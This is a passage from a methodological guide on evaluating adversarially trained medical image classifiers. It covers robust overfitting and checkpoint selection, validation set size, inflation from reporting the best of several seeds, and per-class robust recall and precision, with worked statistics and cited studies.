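| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 | 89.8 | 90.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 86.1 | 86.6 |
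| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 52.7 | 54.1 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 63.0 | 49.5 |

On the first three datasets, clean accuracy rose slightly while robust accuracy fell. A researcher who watched only clean accuracy would have kept training and chosen a late, less robust checkpoint. Watching robust accuracy on the training images would not have helped either.

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) examines the test images that a network classified correctly under attack at its peak but not at the end of training. The final network still classified more than 95% of these images correctly when they were not perturbed. Further training had moved the decision boundary closer to the images but rarely past them.

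*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the decline on CIFAR-10 is smaller at an attack budget of 2/255 than at larger budgets. Medical studies with small budgets may therefore see a smaller decline, but small training sets probably make it larger.

### A published gain that early stopping could match

Early stopping means keeping the checkpoint that scores best on images held out from training. Rice and colleagues used it to re-examine TRADES, which researchers regarded as a substantial improvement on plain PGD training. Its developers had reported 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end of a longer schedule, robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. The public TRADES code stops after 76 epochs, one epoch after the first learning-rate cut, so anyone who runs it unchanged stops close to peak robust accuracy.

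They then trained a network of the same type with plain PGD and kept the checkpoint with the best test score, which reached 57.7% under the same 20-step attack. Much of the apparent advantage of TRADES had come from comparing a TRADES checkpoint near its peak with a plain PGD network past its peak. Plain PGD's 1.1-point lead in this experiment could be chance, because it comes from single runs. Rice and colleagues also argue that early stopping can match virtually all the recent gains over PGD training, but they directly compare it only with TRADES.

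### How much choosing on the test set matters

The scores of both networks in that comparison came from checkpoints chosen on the test set. To measure how much this had helped, Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and trained a smaller network, a ResNet-18, on the rest. The checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on the 1,000 images had a robust error (100% minus robust accuracy) of 46.9% on the test set, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint chosen by test score.

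The difference is 20 of the 10,000 test images. This is reassuring for older CIFAR-10 papers, because choosing a checkpoint on the test set probably added only a few tenths of a point to their scores. It doesn't justify comparing one method's best checkpoint with another's last, where the error can be as large as the whole decline. The result also doesn't cover papers that used the test set to choose the learning rate or the network as well, and it comes from one training run on one dataset.

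The size of the test set matters most for medical papers. Suppose that ten checkpoints near the peak are equally robust, and that any two of them give different results under attack on a share d of the images. Picking the one with the highest score on N test images then overstates robust accuracy by roughly

$$1.54\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{2N}}$$

where 1.54 is the expected maximum of ten draws from a standard normal distribution. With d = 10%, the excess is 0.3 points on 10,000 images but 1.4 points on 624, the size of the test set in a popular collection of chest X-rays. That would be enough to create some of the improvements that papers report. Since an honest choice cost Rice and colleagues only 0.2 points, authors gain little by taking the risk.

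### Generated training images reduce the decline

Researchers still disagree about what causes robust overfitting. One common explanation is that the training set is too small for the network to learn robustness that carries over to new images. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) provide some of the best evidence for this in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*. They mixed images from an existing CIFAR-10 generator into adversarial training while keeping the number of images per epoch the same. They chose checkpoints by accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack on 1,024 held-out images. The scores below are AutoAttack accuracies on the test set, each after 400 epochs of training.

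| Generated images | Selected epoch | Selected checkpoint (%) | Final checkpoint (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 91 | 54.37 | 45.29 | −9.08 |
| 50,000 | 171 | 55.71 | 48.85 | −6.86 |
| 100,000 | 274 | 58.85 | 53.42 | −5.43 |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.91 | 59.11 | −0.80 |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.76 | 62.77 | +0.01 |
| 1 million | 394 | 63.35 | 63.50 | +0.15 |

With 500,000 generated images, ten times the size of the original training set, the decline disappeared and the choice of checkpoint hardly mattered. Without generated images, the choice of checkpoint changed the score by 9 points. By comparison, the standard deviation across five runs with a million generated images was only 0.12 points.

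Medical researchers can't assume that they would get the same benefit, because it depends on the quality of the generated images. When Wang and colleagues used a setting that produced much poorer images, AutoAttack accuracy was 57.78% instead of 63.35%. A generator trained on a few thousand scans may also produce poor images, or images whose labels a radiologist would dispute.

### Current practice

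Several recent papers report results for two checkpoints, usually labelled "best" and "last". In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) compare rules for updating a network's weights. They count a CIFAR-10 image as robust only if it withstands three kinds of perturbation budget. The standard rule, SGD, led the newer Muon by 40.37% to 39.27% at the selected checkpoints, but Muon led by 37.83% to 35.07% at the end of training. Reporting both results shows that the winner depends on the checkpoint. Yan and colleagues chose checkpoints using a small validation subset and acknowledge that their procedure may have introduced selection bias.

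*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) also reports both checkpoints and uses held-out data to choose the better one. Its new training method, BETA-AT, performs about as well as older methods at the selected checkpoint and much better at the last, because it avoids robust overfitting. This helps researchers who can't spare images for validation. In other recent work, the gap between the best and final checkpoints has almost closed. It is at most 0.3 points under AutoAttack for the leading methods compared in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025).

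In medical imaging, Mouton and colleagues stopped training early based on performance on an adversarial validation set. They don't give scores for the final checkpoints, so their study can't show how much robust overfitting occurs on MedMNIST.

### Sixteen validation images

Many medical datasets leave little room for a validation set. *Large Dataset of Labeled Optical Coherence Tomography (OCT) and Chest X-Ray Images* (Kermany, 2018) includes a well-known example, a collection of chest X-rays from children in Guangzhou, split into training and test sets from separate patients. Many researchers use the Kaggle copy, which has 5,216 training images, 624 test images and a validation folder with 16 images, eight normal and eight with pneumonia.

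The formula for test-sampling error also applies to validation images. At 60% robust accuracy, 16 images give a standard error of 12.2 points. This overstates the difficulty of choosing between two checkpoints, because researchers test both on the same images and many of those are equally easy or hard for both. The standard error of the difference between them is

$$\sqrt{\frac{d-\Delta^2}{m}}$$

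where m is the number of validation images, Δ the true difference in robust accuracy, and d again the share of images on which they differ under attack. The table assumes that one checkpoint is truly 2 points better, that d is 10%, and that researchers break ties at random.

| Validation images | Value of one image (points) | Standard error of one score (points) | Standard error of the difference (points) | Chance of choosing the better checkpoint |
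|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6.25 | 12.2 | 7.9 | 59% |
| 200 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 81% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 98% |

With 16 images, choosing a checkpoint is little better than chance. The full decline of 8.2 points on CIFAR-10 would be only about 1.3 images, so researchers could easily miss it. A real run may also have a hundred or more checkpoints, but 16 images allow only 17 different scores. Several checkpoints will usually tie for the top score, and which one the paper reports then depends on how the software breaks ties. Two hundred images are enough to detect a large decline but not to find the exact peak.

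*Pediatric Pneumonia Detection from Chest X-Rays* (2026), which does not test adversarial attacks, calls the 16 validation images insufficient for early stopping. It divides the 5,216 training images into new training, validation and test sets, with 521 images for validation. That reduces the standard error of one score to about 2.1 points. But the software function it uses splits the images at random within each class without grouping them by patient, so X-rays of the same child can end up in both training and validation. PneumoniaMNIST, a reduced version of the same collection, comes with a larger validation set than the original. According to TensorFlow, a software library that distributes it, its makers set aside a tenth of the original training set, or 524 images, for validation.

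### A procedure for choosing

Authors should divide the data by patient before training. Otherwise, the network may recognise features of patients it has already seen, which keeps the validation score high after performance on new patients has begun to fall. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019) provides a good example. Its validation set contains all the studies of 500 randomly chosen patients, 2,991 images in total. If these images were independent, the standard error of an accuracy of 60% would be 0.9 percentage points. If the network classified each patient's images either all correctly or all incorrectly, it would be at least 2.2 points. Authors should therefore report the number of patients as well as the number of images.

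Setting aside 1,000 images would take almost a fifth of the training data in the Guangzhou collection. Researchers can instead divide the training patients into five folds, train five times with a different fold held out, and average the validation curves. They then pick one epoch from the averaged curve, retrain on all the training patients and stop at that epoch. This uses every training image for validation but requires five more runs. It also assumes that the curve peaks at about the same epoch in each run, which is more plausible if the learning-rate schedule stays the same.

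The validation attack should have several steps and stay the same throughout training, including its budget, step size and random starting points. A one-step attack can miss a loss of robustness, especially if training also uses one. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a network trained against FGSM whose accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, even though it still withstood FGSM. A multi-step validation attack detects both this failure and robust overfitting, which is a different problem. Forty steps on 1,024 images take about 41,000 gradient computations, compared with roughly 550,000 for one epoch of ten-step adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Authors can save AutoAttack for the checkpoints they report.

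They also need to name the selection metric and a tie-breaking rule before training starts. If the paper's main result is balanced accuracy under attack, the same measure should select the checkpoint. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026), an audit of software that detects computer intrusions, shows how a poorly matched metric can distort a comparison. When the auditors chose checkpoints by the lowest loss on harmless validation data, one type of network had a large lead over a simpler type. For six of the ten simpler networks, this rule picked the first checkpoint evaluated. The gap between the two types was much smaller at the final checkpoints.

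When authors repeat training, they should apply the same checkpoint-selection rule separately within each run. Choosing which runs to report is a different decision. For every run, authors should report the clean and robust test accuracy of both the selected and the final checkpoint, along with the selected epoch.

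## Decide which training run to report

Training a method n times, with the same checkpoint rule in each run, produces n networks and n scores, but a paper's abstract usually has room for only one score. Reporting the highest overstates what the method achieves, and the overstatement grows with the number of runs and the spread between their scores. A hospital that needs only one network can still sensibly keep the best one, as long as the score reported for it comes from images that were not used to train or choose it.

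### The expected best of n runs

Treat the n scores as independent draws from one distribution, and let F(x) be the probability that a single run scores x or less. The highest score is x or less only if all n scores are, which has probability F(x)ⁿ. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of public model rankings, uses this to derive the gap between the expected maximum and the mean:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max]-\mathbb{E}[X]=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left(F(x)-F(x)^n\right)dx$$

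F(x) lies between 0 and 1, so raising it to the nth power can't increase it. With two or more runs, the gap is therefore positive whenever the scores vary, whatever their distribution.

The size of the gap does depend on the shape. For normally distributed scores with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected maximum is μ + cₙσ, where

$$c_n=n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,\phi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

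and φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the same integral for any rank, and the University of Washington has a table of values. Its entry for the highest of three, 0.346, is a misprint for 0.846; the CBU statistics Wiki's *Quick formula for the expected value of a Normal order statistic* gives 0.85.

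The next table applies the formula to a method with a mean robust accuracy of 60%. The last column is the chance that the best of n runs beats one further run of the same method.

| Runs | cₙ | Expected best if σ = 2 (%) | Expected best if σ = 0.2 (%) | Chance of beating one further run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.564 | 61.1 | 60.1 | 67% |
| 3 | 0.846 | 61.7 | 60.2 | 75% |
| 5 | 1.163 | 62.3 | 60.2 | 83% |
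| 10 | 1.539 | 63.1 | 60.3 | 91% |
| 20 | 1.867 | 63.7 | 60.4 | 95% |

A mean of 60% is within the range that Mouton and colleagues measured for their adversarially trained networks. A standard deviation of 2 points is higher than most published values for adversarial training. For example, *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025), which defends against attacks that change only a few pixels, reports standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.7 points over three runs. But 2 points is far below the spread of the ordinarily trained networks that Le and Cao verified.

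The five runs of Cho and colleagues had a mean of 22.31% under PGD and a standard deviation of 0.16 points. The formula predicts a best score of 22.50% for these runs, and the actual best was 22.52%. The formula fails when scores spread over most of the scale. It predicts a best certified robustness of about 116% for Le and Cao's ten MNIST networks at ε = 0.006.

### A best run against a baseline's only run

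Suppose a team trains its own method five times, reports the best score and compares it with a single run of a baseline. Both methods have a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 2 points, so the new one is no improvement. On average, the team will still report about 62.3% against 60%. Each of the six runs is equally likely to be the highest, so the team's reported score beats the baseline five times in six. In about 55% of such comparisons, the lead is 2 points or more, which many papers would present as progress.

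Reporting the best of five runs for the baseline too removes the bias only if both methods vary equally between runs. A method with a mean of 59.5% and a standard deviation of 3 points has an expected best result of 63.0% over five runs. A method with a higher mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 1 point has an expected best of only 61.2%, so comparing best runs favors the less stable method.

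Authors can also choose seeds by the difference between two methods. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) describes "seed hacking", in which researchers pick a few seeds that favour their method over the baseline. If a team trains two equally good methods with five seeds and reports only the seed that most favours its own, its expected lead is 1.163 × √2 × 2, or about 3.3 points. This assumes that a seed's effect on one method is unrelated to its effect on the other.

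### How large the inflation is in practice

The largest measurements come from tabular data rather than images. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) used random forests on 1,965 two-class datasets to compare the best AUC over several seeds with the average. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and a random forest combines many partly random decision trees. The right-hand column below is cₙ times 0.0103, a standard deviation chosen to match the first row.

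| Seeds | Measured inflation (AUC) | Normal formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 25 | 0.021 | 0.020 |
| 50 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| 100 | 0.026 | 0.026 |

The inflation grows almost exactly as the formula predicts. Logistic regression, which reaches the same solution from every seed, showed none.

The absolute size of the inflation is less certain. In another of Roth's experiments, picking the best of ten seeds raised AUC by 0.045 on average, almost three times the value in the table. In a third experiment, which varied the number of rows in each dataset, the inflation was 0.137 with 50 rows, 0.059 with 2,000 and 0.007 with 5,000. Roth concludes that it vanishes by 5,000 rows. But the 50-row and 2,000-row figures come from 239 datasets and the 5,000-row figure from a different group of 152, so the change of datasets may explain some of the sudden drop. Roth also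 leaves open whether the results apply to images. The inflation was largest on small datasets, which many medical researchers work with.

### Real differences and test-set luck

A run can score highest because its network is more robust, or because this particular test set happens to suit it. Write the score of the network from seed s on test set A as

$$X_A(s)=\mu_A+q(s)+e_A(s)$$

Here μ_A is the average score of all seeds on that test set, q(s) is the amount by which this network is truly better or worse than average, and e_A(s) is luck with these images. On a second test set of the same size, q(s) stays the same and the luck is drawn afresh. If ρ is the correlation between the networks' scores on the two sets, then

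$$\rho=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(e)},\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[X_B(s)-\mu_B\mid X_A(s)\right]=\rho\,\left(X_A(s)-\mu_A\right)$$

The expected lead on the second set is the first lead multiplied by the correlation ρ, at least when scores are roughly normal. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The expected lead ranges from zero when ρ = 0 to the whole first lead when ρ = 1.

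Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, measured how much a run's advantage in ordinary accuracy on one set of CIFAR-10 test images carries over to another. He trained a small ResNet 60,000 times with different seeds. Mean accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. He then split the 10,000 test images in half. The top quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, and the best run on the first half was not above average on the second.

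Whether a network classifies one image correctly is almost independent of whether it classifies another correctly. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one test image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of networks would get both right, and 21.83% did. A high score is therefore mostly due to chance on borderline images, and that luck doesn't carry over to a new set of images.

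Jordan also gives a way to estimate the real variation between networks. Let s² be the variance of the runs' scores on N test images, and vᵢ the variance over runs of the result for image i, which is 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. Then

$$\hat{\sigma}^2_{\text{real}}=\frac{N}{N-1}\left(s^2-\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}v_i\right)$$

The subtracted term is the variance that independent coin flips would produce. Subtracting it reduces the standard deviation for CIFAR-10 from 0.15 points to 0.033. The formula also works for robust accuracy, because an image either withstands the attack or doesn't. With five runs, the variance estimate is rough and can be negative.

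The subtracted term also equals d/(2N), where d is again the share of images on which two networks differ under attack, so it can be used to check published results quickly. If two of Cho and colleagues' networks differed on about 5% of the 10,000 test images, luck alone would account for the whole spread in their five runs. A difference of that size seems likely, so their best seed is probably no more robust than the others on new images.

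Jordan did find real differences between runs in networks trained for only four epochs, in one large language model whose fine-tuning was unstable, and on test images that differed from the training images. Across 1,000 ImageNet networks, the estimated real standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object. Adversarial examples also differ from anything an ordinarily trained network has seen, so real differences in robustness would be unsurprising.

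### Lucky seeds and certified robustness

Le and Cao repeated Jordan's test on certified robustness. They had verified 100 images for each of their ten seeds, so they split the images into two sets of 50 and correlated the seeds' scores on one set with their scores on the other. The table applies the results to the earlier example, a run that scored 62.3% when the average was 60%, and shows that run's expected score on a second test set with the same average.

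| Networks and measure | Correlation | Expected second score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary accuracy | 3.1% | 60.1 |
| Mars images, certified, ε = 0.0006 | 31.1% | 60.7 |
| Mars images, certified, ε = 0.0003 | 83.4% | 61.9 |
| MNIST, certified, ε = 0.008 | 96.6% | 62.2 |
| MNIST, certified, ε = 0.006 | 98.9% | 62.3 |

The CIFAR-10 correlation is the one Le and Cao quote from Jordan. The other rows are the lowest and highest values for each dataset.

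On MNIST, some seeds really did produce more robust networks, and the best one would very probably stay ahead on new digits. Le and Cao read the Mars results as a sign that a lucky seed may not keep its lead. But ten networks are too few to estimate such a low correlation precisely. The usual 95% confidence interval for the 31.1% correlation runs from about −40% to 79%, so the lead might vanish or mostly survive.

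The correlation is also low because the test sets are small. With only 50 images, chance can strongly affect the results. Its effect averages out as images are added, while real differences between runs remain. If the true correlation is 31.1% with 50 images per set, it would be about 47% with 100 and 90% with 1,000. A correlation from a split test set therefore applies only to sets the same size as each part of the split.

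In a related result, *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) shows that choosing the top scorer among equally good models inflates its total score by an amount that grows with the square root of the number of observations. The first quarter of the observations therefore contributes half of the inflation. The average inflation per image halves each time the number of images quadruples.

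Neither study used adversarially trained medical classifiers. Authors with ten or more runs can split their own test set by patient and publish the correlation, which requires no extra training.

### Keeping the best network for a hospital

A hospital installs one network, so it has good reason to want the best one available. In the PyTorch forum thread *Choose a random seed that generates median or best validation loss*, a user called Introvert asked which of five trained networks to use. Another user, K. Frank, answered that this depends on the purpose. Someone who wants a good network can keep the one with the best validation result, while someone who studies training methods should report the median or the whole distribution. Neither should use the test set to choose.

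Le and Cao object to keeping the most robust seed, arguing that it amounts to tuning the seed after verification. This is right if researchers use the same images to select the network and to compute its published score, but not if they select it on separate validation images, as they do when choosing learning rates. Le and Cao also argue that a gain from changing the seed gives little confidence that the network has learned the structure of the problem. That is a fair reason for caution about unfamiliar images, but it doesn't make the chosen network any less robust on the images in a fresh test.

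How much a hospital gains from choosing the best training run depends on how much the runs differ in true robust accuracy. Suppose five networks have true robust accuracies that average 60% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and any two of them differ on 10% of 200 validation images under attack. Chance adds a standard deviation of 1.6 points to the validation scores, which brings their total standard deviation to about 2.5 points. The best validation score is expected to be 63.0%, but the network with that score has a true robust accuracy of 61.8% on average. The figure to report is the network's accuracy on an untouched test set, which would be about 61.8%.

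If the true standard deviation were only 0.2 points, the best validation score would still be about 61.9%, but the chosen network would be only 0.03 points better than average. Selection would do no harm here, but it would waste four training runs. Publishing the validation score would be a mistake in both cases.

The 61.8% figure applies to this network. If the hospital retrains once on next year's scans, it should expect about 60%. If it again trains five networks and selects one in the same way, it can expect 61.8% on average. Training five networks and keeping the best on validation is in effect a different method from training one, and it takes five times as much training compute. For a fair comparison, the baseline also needs five runs and the same selection step. Measuring the spread of the whole procedure requires repeating it several times.

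Authors should also choose the run based on the property they intend to claim. In *Experimental and Numerical Investigations on Robustness*, Peng, Shen and colleagues (2023) tested how ordinary scanner noise, rather than an attacker, affected networks that sorted CT slices into four parts of the body. From ten cross-validation networks, they kept the one with the highest F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) on the test set, 99.7%. They then scanned a life-size model of a human body 150 times per site at the scanner's lowest dose. The noise changed the network's prediction for the chest slice in 57.3% of the scans.

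When they retrained the network 100 times with identical settings, only 14 of the networks had robustness problems at that dose. By choosing the network with the highest clean score, they had picked one with a weakness that most of its retrained copies didn't share. A team that retrained only once would have had an 86% chance of missing the problem, and with five runs the chance would still have been 47%.

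### Other ways to summarise the runs

The choice of summary statistic can change which run appears best. *The FID Lottery* (2026) shows this for image generators using FID, a score that compares generated images with real ones, where lower is better. It trained networks with 25 different seeds, sampled images from each network ten times, and ranked the seeds by their mean, lowest and highest FID. The three rankings disagreed, and the seed with the best single result did not have the best average. Authors should therefore state which summary statistic they will use before they see the scores.

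For a claim about a training method, the best default is to report the mean and list every run. The mean estimates the result someone can expect from training once, and adding runs doesn't systematically raise it. The mean of the five runs in the earlier example (40%, 42%, 43%, 44% and 47%) is 43.2%.

The median run scores 43%. Unlike the mean, this score comes from an actual network, which authors can release and analyse in detail without having chosen it for its success. The median is also less affected by one failed run, which is a disadvantage if readers need to know about failed runs.

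The worst run, at 40%, matters to anyone who will train once and can't check the result. A sixth run would have a one-in-six chance of scoring even lower. Like the best run, the worst tends to become more extreme as authors train more networks, so it can't be interpreted without the number of runs.

Authors can avoid choosing a run by averaging the outputs of all n networks. The resulting ensemble is a single classifier, and its score can differ a good deal from the average score of its members. Jordan trained one set of CIFAR-10 networks without augmentation and another on a fifth of the data. Both sets averaged 87.5% clean accuracy, but large ensembles reached 91.2% for the first set and 89.8% for the second. To measure robust accuracy, authors have to attack the combined output with access to every member's gradients, because perturbations computed against one network may not work against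 the ensemble. A hospital using the ensemble also has to run n networks on every image. A single ensemble doesn't show how much the result would change with another set of seeds.

### Expected-best curves

Some readers want to know how good a network they could get if they trained n times and kept the best. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, propose plotting the expected best validation score against n. This needs no further training, because the B runs that authors already have are enough to estimate it. With the scores sorted from lowest, x₍₁₎, to highest, x₍B₎, the estimate is

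$$\hat{E}_n=\sum_{i=1}^{B}x_{(i)}\left[\left(\frac{i}{B}\right)^n-\left(\frac{i-1}{B}\right)^n\right]$$

The bracketed term is the probability that x₍ᵢ₎ is the highest of n scores drawn at random with replacement from the B scores.

The curve can show that the better method depends on how many trials are run. Dodge and colleagues tried 50 random settings each for logistic regression and a convolutional network for grading the sentiment of film reviews. Logistic regression had the higher expected best score with fewer than about ten trials, and the convolutional network did better with more. Their trials varied both the settings and the seed, whereas runs that differ only in the seed give a curve that reflects seed variation alone.

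Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that this estimate is too low on average. They recommend drawing the n scores without replacement, which removes the bias. The two estimates below treat the five scores above as validation scores.

| Runs to choose from | Dodge and colleagues (%) | Tang and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.2 | 43.2 |
| 2 | 44.5 | 44.8 |
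| 3 | 45.2 | 45.7 |
| 4 | 45.6 | 46.4 |
| 5 | 45.9 | 47.0 |

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) accept in their reply, *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, that their estimate is biased, but they show that it varies less. In their simulations it had the smaller mean squared error. With 15 to 30 trials for each of two text classifiers, it also led less often to the wrong conclusion about which was better.

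The dispute matters most at the right-hand end of the curve. When n equals B, the unbiased estimate is the highest observed score, which is as unstable as the result of a single run. Researchers can avoid most of this problem by training more networks than the largest n they plot. Reliable intervals are harder to obtain. Tang and colleagues resampled sets of 50 scores to compute nominal 95% intervals for the expected best score, and by n = 20 these contained the true value only about 70% of the time.

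Five adversarial training runs are too few for a reliable curve of either kind. Authors who cannot run more should list the five validation scores alongside the five test scores so that readers can calculate the expected best score.

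## Break robust accuracy down by class

Five training runs can have nearly the same robust accuracy and still all miss most of the cancers. Robust accuracy counts every image equally, so on a test set with nine benign images for every malignant one, it mainly measures performance on benign images. Readers need the results for each class and the spread of those results between runs.

### Two models under the same attack

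Suppose researchers attack two models on the same 900 benign and 100 malignant images. Model A still correctly classifies 810 benign and 20 malignant images, and model B 720 benign and 70 malignant. The table shows their confusion matrices side by side, with one row for each true class and one column for each predicted class.

| True class | A: predicted benign | A: predicted malignant | B: predicted benign | B: predicted malignant |
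|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 810 | 90 | 720 | 180 |
| Malignant | 80 | 20 | 30 | 70 |

Let nᵢⱼ be the number of images of class i that the model assigns to class j. For each class k,

$$\mathrm{recall}_k=\frac{n_{kk}}{\sum_j n_{kj}},\qquad \mathrm{precision}_k=\frac{n_{kk}}{\sum_i n_{ik}},\qquad \mathrm{F1}_k=\frac{2\cdot\mathrm{precision}_k\cdot\mathrm{recall}_k}{\mathrm{precision}_k+\mathrm{recall}_k}$$

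Recall is the share of a class's images that the model labels correctly. Precision is the share of the images the model assigns to a class that actually belong to it. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low. In a two-class task, clinicians call recall on the diseased class sensitivity and recall on the healthy class specificity.

A macro average is the unweighted mean of a metric over the classes, and balanced accuracy is macro-averaged recall. Ordinary accuracy is micro-averaged recall, which pools all the images first and so gives larger classes more weight (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026, *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*).

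The last column below describes a model that answers "benign" whatever the image. All figures are percentages.

| Metric | Model A | Model B | Always "benign" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.0 | 79.0 | 90.0 |
| Malignant recall (sensitivity) | 20.0 | 70.0 | 0.0 |
| Benign recall (specificity) | 90.0 | 80.0 | 100.0 |
| Malignant precision | 18.2 | 28.0 | undefined |
| Malignant F1 | 19.0 | 40.0 | 0.0 |
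| Macro F1 | 54.8 | 63.6 | 47.4 |
| Balanced accuracy | 55.0 | 75.0 | 50.0 |

Model A's accuracy is 4 points higher than model B's, but A misses 80 cancers and B misses 30. Model B finds 50 more cancers and raises 90 more false alarms. Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, but B is the better model if a missed cancer is more than 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) pairs the confusion matrix with a matrix of weights, one for each kind of error, so that authors can state how bad they consider each to be.

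The model that always predicts "benign" has the highest accuracy of the three, and no attack can lower it, because its prediction doesn't depend on the image. A verifier would certify every benign image at any perturbation budget. A defence can therefore raise robust accuracy just by making the network predict the common class more often.

Balanced accuracy exposes that model but can still hide a large gap in recall between classes. Mouton and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 73.85% under AutoAttack on PneumoniaMNIST. Recall could be about 74% for both classes, or 99% for one and 49% for the other. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for validating image analysis, warns that multi-class metrics may hide poor performance on individual classes and advises reporting per-class metrics as well.

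Authors should also print the formula they used for balanced accuracy. *SERA-Net* (Sahoo, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) sorts brain scans into four classes of 400 test images each. Because the classes are the same size, the mean of their recalls must equal the accuracy, which is 95.4%, yet the paper reports a balanced accuracy of 97.0%. That figure matches a different calculation, which compares each class in turn with all the others combined and averages sensitivity and specificity. High specificity is easy to reach in this calculation because three quarters of the images belong to the other classes.

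### Robust recall is a worst case for each class

The definition of robust accuracy carries over to a single class. With n_k test images of class k,

$$\mathrm{RR}_k=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}\;\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i+\delta)=k\right],\qquad \mathrm{RA}_\varepsilon=\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}\,\mathrm{RR}_k$$

RR_k is the robust recall of class k. The attacker perturbs each image separately, so the worst case for one class doesn't affect the worst case for another, and robust accuracy is exactly the average of the RR_k weighted by class size. A weak attack may overestimate robust recall more for one class than for another.

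With two classes, a wrong prediction can only be the other class. An attack that causes as many errors as possible therefore determines all four cells of the confusion matrix. It also produces the lowest possible precision, because it leaves the fewest true positives and creates the most false positives.

That precision is for an attack on every image, both benign and malignant. Someone who wants to hide cancers would attack only the malignant images, and someone who wants to bill for unnecessary treatment would attack only the benign ones. Suppose model B classifies 855 benign and 90 malignant images correctly before any attack.

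| Images attacked | Cancers found | False alarms | Malignant precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 45 | 66.7 |
| Malignant only | 70 | 45 | 60.9 |
| Benign only | 90 | 180 | 33.3 |
| All | 70 | 180 | 28.0 |

Precision under attack therefore ranges from 28% to 61% for the same network and attack budget. The robust recalls stay at 70% and 80% because each is computed only on attacked images of its own class.

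Precision also changes with prevalence, the share π of images that are malignant:

$$\mathrm{precision}=\frac{\pi\cdot\mathrm{recall}}{\pi\cdot\mathrm{recall}+(1-\pi)(1-\mathrm{specificity})}$$

For model B, with every image attacked, the formula gives a precision of 78% on a test set that is half malignant, 28% when 10% of images are malignant, and 3.4% when 1% are, which is closer to the rate in a screening programme. Many researchers balance their test sets, so the precision they report can be far higher than it would be in a clinic. F1 has the same problem because it is calculated partly from precision.

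### With more classes, the errors depend on the attack

An attack on a seven-class network succeeds if the network predicts any of the six wrong classes. AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, and the first to succeed determines the column of the confusion matrix in which the image is counted. Running the attacks in a different order could move hundreds of images between columns without changing the recall of any class.

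*Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification* (Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto, 2021) shows that attacks can push predictions towards a few classes, and that these classes differ between networks. The paper tested universal perturbations, each a single pattern that the attacker adds to every image. On skin photographs, the attacked Inception V3 network classified most images as either actinic keratosis, a precancerous condition, or dermatofibroma, a harmless growth, while a VGG16 network classified most as benign keratosis. On retinal scans, Inception V3 tended to predict abnormal vessel growth, and ResNet-50 tended to predict diabetic swelling.

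Such a shift can greatly reduce the precision of a small class. Only 98 of the 3,015 skin images in the test set show actinic keratosis. If an attack moved the predictions for half of the test images into that class, its precision could not exceed 6.5%, even with perfect recall. If the attack moved those predictions into other classes instead, precision for actinic keratosis might stay high.

A two-class example from the same study shows why one overall rate is not enough. Hirano and colleagues tested VGG16 and VGG19 on 540 chest X-rays, half of them normal. Their universal perturbations changed nearly the same share of predictions in both networks, 49.8% for VGG16 and 49.3% for VGG19, but VGG16 then called most of the images pneumonia, while VGG19 called most of them normal. A hospital using VGG16 would get many false alarms, and one using VGG19 would miss most of its pneumonia patients.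 When Hirano and colleagues limited the largest change to any pixel instead of the overall size of the perturbation, both networks called most images normal.

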